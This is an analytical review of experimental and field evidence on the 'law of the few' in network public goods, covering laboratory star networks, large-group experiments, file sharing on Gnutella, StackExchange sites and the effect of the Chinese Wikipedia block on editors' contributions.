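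In the first 25 periods, as many as five of the eight people made more than 2 units at once, but all but one eventually gave up. Once a hub had reached the predicted output, the position was very stable. Across the groups with predicted outputs above 2, van Leeuwen and colleagues counted 319 such stars up to period 65, and the hub cut output in only 12 of them. The hubs that cut output gained a little at first but lost about seven times as much over the following periods.

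The rewards raise the hub's output here, unlike in a one-shot game, because people who produce more can win links in later periods.

Eight units is twice the efficient amount of four, because a fifth unit costs 55 points and is worth only 3 to each of eight people. But the group still does better in a star with 8 units, where average earnings without the rewards are about 88 points, than in one with 2, where they are about 77. The table's average of 68 is lower because it includes the early periods, when several people were paying to compete and only one could win.

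Gratitude for links explains little of the hubs' extra output. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this by imposing the links from the earlier groups on new groups and paying the same rewards of 66 points. People in the new groups could not win or lose links through their output, and only a handful of hubs produced more than was in their own interest.

These stars are the clearest laboratory evidence for the law of the few among active players, because the spokes contributed nothing. One person in four was active in the smaller groups and one in eight in the larger ones. However, the comparison covers only two group sizes, and the stars were common only with a reward that is not in the original model.

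In a larger group, the same reward per link also gives the hub more in total. Groups of four with a reward of 66 behaved much like groups of eight with a reward of 22. In both cases, a successful challenger could expect 132 points in rewards. With a reward of 22 in a group of 100, the same calculation implies that the hub would have to make 40 units. Only 1% of the group would be active, but total output would grow with group size, whereas in the theorem it stays fixed.

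### People who differ in cost or taste

Differences between people can also help determine who becomes the hub. In *In search of stars*, Goeree, Riedl and Ule studied a game in which people chose only their links. The predicted star networks did not form among identical people, but they often formed when some people had lower link costs or were more valuable to others.

Chen, Lane and McDonald (2025), in *Endogenous network formation in local public goods*, tested Kinateder and Merlino's model with participants who differed in production cost or in how much they valued the good. The results supported the model's main predictions about how core-periphery networks form. But participants often produced more and formed more links than predicted, which sometimes reduced efficiency. Their behaviour moved somewhat closer to the equilibrium with repeated play.

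The extra output does not contradict the law of the few, but the extra links could if many of them went to people outside the core.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the law of the few arises in real networks because different kinds of people sort themselves into different roles. Earlier experiments partly support this explanation. In Goyal and colleagues' groups, low-cost players became hubs more often, but the number of hubs did not fall. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' groups, identical people formed stable stars once the reward for being the hub was large enough, so stars can form without differences between people.

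A direct comparison would need the same game played by identical people. Chen (2023) registered a companion experiment of this kind in *Endogenous Network Formation in Local Public Goods with Homogenous Agents*.

### Groups of up to 100 people

Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019), in *Network Formation in Large Groups*, varied group size, with 1,096 participants playing in fixed groups of 4, 8, 50 or 100. Each group played one practice round and five paid rounds of six minutes. The first minute of each round was a trial, and one randomly chosen second from the other five minutes determined people's pay. As in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, people could change their effort and links at any time.

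Access to y units was worth y(29 − y) points up to 14 units, and each further unit added 1 point. Each unit of effort cost 11 points, and a player could make at most 20 units. A link cost 95 points. The stand-alone amount was therefore 9 units, which cost 99 points, only slightly more than a link. As a result, only one player can be active in equilibrium if information travels a single step.

In this experiment, half of a person's output also reached people two links away, so a star network can form around either a producer or a connector. A producer at the hub makes 9 units and earns 81 points, while the people linked to the hub make nothing and earn 85 each.

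With whole units of effort, the star around a connector is only approximately an equilibrium, and only in the larger groups. Eighteen spokes make 1 unit each and earn about 79 points, slightly less than the 81 they could earn alone. The other spokes make nothing and earn 85. The hub earns 214. (The paper gives 198, which would be correct only if the formula for the first 14 units also applied to the rest.)

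Choi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If m people out of n contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, the coefficient equals 1 − m/n, so it rises with group size even if the number of contributors stays the same. The table uses this formula to convert each coefficient into an equivalent number of equal contributors, and covers the groups in which people saw only their own earnings.

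| Group size | Gini coefficient of incoming links | Equivalent number of people | Gini coefficient of effort | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 0.58 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 11 | 0.75 | 25 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that people abide by the law of the few, and the evidence on links supports this. The equivalent number of link recipients grows much more slowly than the group. In groups of both 50 and 100, only about three or four people received more than 5% of the links over a round. Most of the others never held the lead, even for a second.

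The evidence on effort is weaker. The equivalent share of contributors fell from about half in groups of four to a quarter in groups of 50, but it was still a quarter in groups of 100. The number of people who did substantial work therefore seems to have grown with the group.

The average efforts in the paper imply a total output of about 163 units in groups of 50 and 371 in groups of 100, compared with 9 or 18 units in the predicted stars. The two most connected people made about 17% of the total in groups of 50 and 8% in groups of 100. Everyone else made 2.8 units on average in groups of 50 and 3.5 in groups of 100, compared with 2.7 in the small groups. If the theorem described these groups, that average would fall towards zero as the groups grew.

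This part of the experiment had only four groups of 50 and three groups of 100, so differences between those two sizes are uncertain. But total output was too far above the prediction for the small number of groups to explain it.

### Mistakes or attempts to win links?

Some of the extra effort may have been a mistake. Effort can't be negative, so people who would do best to contribute nothing can err only by contributing too much. A count of active players includes everyone who makes this error, even by a single unit.

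In the large groups, much of the effort directly returned less than it cost. Someone with a link to a hub who made 15 units gained 1 point from each of those units, but each cost them 11 points. Effort outside the two leading positions also declined steadily during the rounds, as it would if people were learning. But some people may have worked hard as a strategy to attract links, rather than by mistake.

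Errors are a less convincing explanation for the results in Goyal and colleagues' groups of four. Players who were not hubs made about 3 or 4 units each, close to the best response to their neighbours' output. Ignoring outputs of one unit or less would therefore not make the law of the few hold for active players in that experiment.

### How visible earnings changed the hubs

In Choi and colleagues' small groups, the most connected person made 8.8 units on average, close to the predicted 9. In the large groups, the most connected person averaged 15.1 units and the second most connected averaged 13.2. In one group of 100, a person attracted many links by making 20 units and then cut back, and most of the links moved to a rival who was still making 20.

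Contests like this lowered the competitors' payoffs. In groups of 50, the median payoff was 48.5 points for the most connected person, 51 for the runner-up and 118 for everyone else. In groups of 100, the most connected person did better, with a median of 153, perhaps because a hub with more spokes also receives more from them. The runner-up had a median of only 42.5, compared with 140.5 for everyone else.

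In half of the groups at each size, coloured borders on the screen showed how much everyone was earning. This made little difference to effort in the small groups. In the large groups, it reduced the effort of the most connected person by 61% and that of the second most connected by 68%. The most common effort in both positions fell to zero, which means that many hubs only passed on what others had produced.

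The most connected person's median payoff roughly tripled in the large groups combined, although the estimate for groups of 100 alone is smaller and imprecise. Everyone else earned 11% less. Choi and colleagues describe the same contrast between groups of 8 and groups of 50 in *Connectors and Influencers*.

Their explanation is that people in a large group find it hard to work out what different choices would earn them. When challengers can see that very active people earn little, they hold back, and the hub can produce less without losing links. In one group of 100 with visible earnings, the hub began at 14 units and gradually cut back, and nobody responded with a large effort.

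People outside the two leading positions also made 28% less effort when earnings were visible, which suggests that some of their earlier effort was a mistake. But effort was about as concentrated as before. Its Gini coefficients correspond to 13 equal contributors in groups of 50 and 26 in groups of 100. For incoming links, the equivalent numbers were 8 and 19, so the share of network contributors no longer fell as group size rose from 50 to 100.

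The visible earnings also provide some evidence about envy. Hubs in the large groups often earned far more than everyone else, and people kept linking to them even though they could see this. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a hub's envy of free riders can break up a star, because an active hub in a star earns only 4 points less than a spoke. The gap was 40 points in van Leeuwen and colleagues' game without rewards.

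### Links to people who are already popular

Links can also become concentrated because people follow the crowd. In a 2024 experiment, Choi and colleagues had groups of 10 and 50 play Bala and Goyal's linking game. Under one-way flow, groups of 10 came close to the predicted cycle and earned more than 90% of the possible total payoff. Groups of 50 earned less than half, and some people received many more links than others.

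Choi and colleagues found that people in these larger groups tended to link to whoever already had the most links, although this was generally not the best choice. A few people can therefore attract many links in a large group even when the theory predicts that everyone will receive the same number.

Under two-way flow, the networks resembled stars. Groups of 10 achieved close to 90% of the possible payoff, and groups of 50 achieved over 80%. Here, best responses combined with random errors explained most of the departures from the theory. The large-group experiment on effort also used two-way flow, so following popular people is unlikely to explain all of the concentration in that experiment.

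Large groups don't always produce unequal networks. Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2020), in *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, compared three games, including one with public goods, in groups of 8 to 100 people. Links were concentrated on a few people in some experiments and spread evenly in others.

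## Records from communities and organisations

The largest laboratory groups had 100 people, whereas surveys and platform records cover groups of a few dozen to millions. Outside the laboratory, however, researchers don't know what effort and links cost each person, so they can't calculate the ceiling on the number of active players. They can still test whether contributors make up a smaller share of larger groups, but not with most of the records that inspired the law of the few, because each covers one group at one time.

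### The surveys behind the model

Galeotti and Goyal set out to explain a pattern found in earlier surveys. By their account, Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955) found that about 20% of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, were opinion leaders, who look for information and pass it on. Feick and Price (1987) studied about 1,400 people and classed about 25% as "market mavens", who know a lot about many products and often tell others about them.

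A fifth of the 800 women in Decatur is 160 leaders. A similar group of 80,000 might also have 160, or 0.2%, if the number of leaders has a fixed ceiling, but it would have 16,000 if the share is fixed. The Decatur figure fits both, but a share that stayed at 20% in ever larger groups would contradict the theorem. A stable share is quite plausible when people give advice in person, because if each leader has time for only four others, leaders must make up at least a fifth of the group.

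Both surveys found that the leaders were demographically much the same as everyone else, which is why Galeotti and Goyal asked whether the pattern could arise among identical people. But two people of the same age and income can differ in how much they enjoy shopping or how quickly they find a bargain. Even a small difference of this kind can determine who becomes the hub, and a demographic survey would not detect it.

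Galeotti and Goyal also cite Cross and colleagues' (2001) study of 40 managers in Fortune 500 firms, in which 85% of the managers got critical information by talking to a few other people. That percentage doesn't measure how many people the managers relied on in total. If each of the 34 managers consulted three colleagues whom no other manager consulted, there would be 102 sources. The study found that connections were very unequal, so some colleagues probably served many managers.

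### Skew without a shrinking share

A few people can produce most of the output even if the share of members who contribute is the same in large groups as in small ones. Suppose that out of every 100 members of a forum, one writes 100 answers a year, 19 write one each and 80 write none. The top 1% then write 84% of the answers and the active share is 20%, whatever the size of the forum. A forum with a million members would have 200,000 active members.

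Allmis and Merlino cite the Pew Research Center (2024) and earlier studies as evidence that followers and activity have skewed distributions on Facebook, X and TikTok. They consider these patterns consistent with the law of the few, but the patterns are equally consistent with the forum just described. Follower counts come closer than activity to measuring network contributors.

Some platforms also pay contributors. Allmis and Merlino mention TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. Concentration on such a platform may therefore be partly due to competition for money, which the basic model leaves out.

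### Who answers questions on a forum

In *Expertise Networks in Online Communities*, Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic (2007) studied 13,739 people who had posted on a forum for Java programmers. They drew an arrow from each person who started a thread to everyone who replied to it, and sorted people by their position in the resulting network.

| Position in the network | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Core, whose members ask and answer | 12.3% |
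| Usually only answer | 13.0% |
| Usually only ask | 54.9% |
| Connected to the last two groups but not to the core | 17.9% |
| Disconnected | 1.9% |

In their draft, Galeotti and Goyal report that about 55% of the users only asked questions and never answered any. This is slightly too strong, because the group that "usually only" asks can include people whom the core helps but who also answer a beginner's question. Everyone in the top two rows has answered somebody, so at least 25% of the people were active, and the true figure could be much higher.

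A few people answered many questions, and most answered only a few. The most active answered questions from everyone, while less expert users tended to help people who knew even less. This gives more people a chance to be useful than if everyone wanted the same information.

The arrows do not quite measure network contributors, because on the forum the person who answers, rather than the person who asks, decides whom to help and spends the time.

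The 25% figure also excludes people who read the forum without posting. If nine in ten users only read, the same answerers would make up 2.5% of all users. Nonnecke and Preece (2000), in *Lurker demographics*, cite reports that silent readers make up more than 90% of online groups. But the proportion varies a lot. Over three months, 55% of about 60,000 members of 109 email lists posted nothing. Silent readers made up 48% of members in a set of health communities and 84% in a set of technical support communities. A comparison of large and small groups therefore has to account for their topics.

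### File sharing as a network grew

Gnutella was a file-sharing network with no central server. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded its traffic for 24 hours in August 2000. Of the 33,335 computers in their final sample, 66% shared no files. The top 1% shared 37% of all the files, and the top 20% shared 98%.

Adar and Huberman also looked at which computers had files that others were searching for. Of the 11,585 computers that shared files, 63% never answered a search in the recorded traffic, most likely because they had nothing that people wanted. About a third of all the computers shared files, but only about one in eight answered a search. The number of files a computer shared was almost unrelated to the number of searches it answered. The computer that answered the most searches (3,436) shared only 695 files.

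The number of computers that answered searches is the closest measure of network contributors in these data, but it is imperfect. Adar and Huberman captured only some of the replies, so a computer with no recorded replies may have answered searches elsewhere. They also could not see which files people downloaded.

By June 2005, about 2.2 million computers were on Gnutella at once. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, obtained responses from 410,512 of them. Of these, 15% shared nothing, compared with 66% in 2000 and 25% in a 2002 study. Another 4% did not reveal their files. The active share therefore seems to have risen from about a third to about four fifths as the network grew, whereas the law of the few predicts that the share of active players falls.

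The comparison is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues reached less than a fifth of the network. Many of the other computers were behind firewalls or had already left. If none of the computers they missed shared anything, the active share would have been only about 15%. Even under that extreme assumption, about 330,000 computers were sharing files. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005) were more pessimistic about the network that year, reporting in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* that its performance was getting worse.

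Even a reliable rise in sharing would not refute the theorem, which holds costs fixed as the group grows. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people shared more because they had faster connections and because software companies encouraged them to. A search also reached only nearby computers, so adding distant ones did not enlarge the group whose files a person could find. The network held more than 100 million different files, whereas the theorem assumes that everyone wants the same good and that one person's output can replace another's.

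### Question-and-answer sites of different sizes

StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on separate topics. In *The Size Conundrum*, Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2017) analysed 156 of these sites, each with between 1,072 and 547,175 users. They followed each site month by month, which shows how the number of people who answer questions changes as the same community grows or shrinks.

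On most sites, a straight line predicts the monthly number of answerers very accurately from the number of participants. If the number of answerers had a fixed ceiling, the relationship would flatten once a site was large enough. Dev and colleagues conclude that the split between askers, answerers and commenters is stable. These findings are the most direct evidence against a vanishing share of active players, at least among people who take part.

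This evidence has two weaknesses. Site size is measured by the number of participants, so the share of answerers among all readers could still fall. A good straight-line fit also can't rule out a slow decline in the share of answerers among participants. If the number of answerers grew with the square root of the number of participants, for example, that share would tend to zero, but the curve would look almost straight unless the site grew many times over.

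What does change with size is how much people do. On the site about academic life, the fitted relationship is

$$N_a = 6.93\,N_q^{0.18}\,U_a^{0.65},$$

where N_a is the number of answers, N_q the number of questions and U_a the number of answerers. If questions and answerers both double, answers rise by only about 78%, so the average answerer writes 11% less. Dev and colleagues find that most of the people who join as a site grows do very little, while long-standing members of the site write far more answers than the rest.

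On most sites, the number of answers per question falls as the number of users grows. On Super User, a site about computers, a 1% rise in users goes with a 0.95% fall in answers per question. A few sites improve as they grow, such as the one for theoretical computer science, where the same rise goes with a 0.8% increase. Dev and colleagues attribute the usual decline to each extra user adding more questions than answers.

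Inequality does not always rise with size either. Dev and colleagues compared the most and least active 5% of participants by how many questions they asked and answered. The gap was widest on Super User but narrowed as the site grew. It was small on the theoretical computer science site but widened.

Online courses provide some evidence that the share of active contributors falls as groups grow. The education blog e-Literate describes a comparison in which larger classes tended to have a smaller percentage of students who posted, with a correlation of −0.4. Students in a large class may find that somebody has already asked their question, which would be a form of free riding. Class size accounts for about 16% of the variation, so the correlation is moderate, although the blog calls it very small. The comparison leaves out two unusual classes and students who posted only once, and it counts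 people who ask questions as well as people who answer them. The courses also differ in ways other than size.

### When censors blocked Chinese Wikipedia

In October 2005, censors blocked access to Chinese Wikipedia from mainland China for the third time. Editors outside the mainland could still use the site but lost many of their readers and fellow editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, used the block as a natural experiment because it shrank the group for reasons unrelated to the remaining editors' own costs or tastes. They found that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average.

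If people contribute only to get information for themselves, the remaining editors should have done at least as much as before, because they had less work by others to rely on. In the logarithmic example with four active players, each produces a quarter of a unit. If a block removes one of them, the other three could restore the equilibrium by producing a third of a unit each. If the block removes only readers, nothing should change, because contributors in the basic model gain nothing from being read.

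Zhang and Zhu followed 1,707 editors for about four weeks before and four weeks after the start of the block, with a 12-day gap between the two periods. They found no significant fall in the same weeks of 2003 or 2004, although the 2003 check covers only 43 editors.

They also tested several other explanations. The remaining editors might have had fewer new articles to revise, but their contributions to articles that already existed fell by about 48%. The fall was about 41% outside contentious topics. It was about 40% without the most prolific and technically skilled editors, who were the most likely to have used proxy servers. (These percentages, and those in the table below, are converted from the regression coefficients.)

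Zhang and Zhu's own explanation is that editors get social benefits from contributing, which grow with both the amount they contribute and the size of the group. An edit that fewer people will see brings less recognition. If this is right, editors who care more about recognition, or about people on the mainland, should have cut back more.

| Editors outside the block | Estimated fall in contributions |
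|---|---|
| Revealed no personal information on their user page | 38% |
| Revealed all four kinds that Zhang and Zhu recorded | 66% |
| Wrote in simplified characters, as people do on the mainland | 44% |
| Wrote in traditional characters | 13% |

The four kinds of information were a real name, a location, contact details and a link to a page for discussion with other users. Contributions also fell more among editors who had put more effort into user pages and discussion, and among those with a higher percentage of blocked contributors around them. Zhang and Zhu estimate no clear fall for editors with no blocked contributors around them.

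These comparisons fit the social explanation well, but some could also arise because editing is often joint work. A person may find it less worthwhile to start an article if nobody is left to correct or extend it, and editors who wrote in simplified characters probably lost more collaborators as well as more of their audience. The results for personal information are harder to explain this way, especially as Zhang and Zhu allow for editors' effort on their user pages. Under either explanation, a larger group encourages people to contribute, whereas under free riding it would discourage them.

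### More output or more contributors?

HKUST (2011), the university where one of the two economists worked, reported in a summary that the number of contributors fell as the number of users dwindled. The 42.8%, however, measures how much existing editors contributed. Some may have stopped altogether while others carried on as before, but the average doesn't show how many stopped.

Zhang and Zhu report that the number of new contributors had been growing exponentially and dropped sharply when the block began. But the block kept out everyone on the mainland who might have joined. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether people elsewhere became less likely to start contributing, and even weaker evidence about contributors as a share of all users.

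An experiment that varied the number of people in each forum of an online course gave a similar result to the block. *Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person* reports that people contributed more on average in larger forums. They did not ask for help more often, but they wrote many more replies and other conversational posts. Most of the increase came from a subset of people who responded strongly to social contact. This suggests that a larger audience mainly leads certain people to contribute more, though an average per person doesn't show how many people replied at all.

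Social rewards can raise output a great deal without making contributors much more numerous. Suppose that each unit a person produces brings recognition worth s, and that s grows with the size of the group but always stays below the effort cost c. People then behave as if a unit cost c − s, so the theorem still applies, with c − s in place of c. With logarithmic benefits, the stand-alone amount becomes 1/(c − s) − 1, and the number m of active players in a large group must satisfy

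$$m < \frac{1-(c-s)}{k}.$$

With c = 0.5 and k = 0.1, recognition worth 0.4 per unit raises total output from 1 unit to 9, but it raises the maximum number of active players only from four to eight. That limit holds however large the group becomes, so the active share still tends to zero. If a block then shrinks the audience and recognition falls to 0.3, total output drops from 9 units to 4. The direction of the change in Chinese Wikipedia is therefore compatible with the law of the few, even though free riding alone can't explain it.

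If people valued simply being a contributor, however little they gave, a large share of the group might make small contributions, as with warm glow. Rewards for attracting more attention than others could instead reduce the number of contributors, as they did in the laboratory when people competed for links. To tell which effect is strongest, researchers would have to record how many people start and stop contributing as their audience changes, and how many read without contributing.
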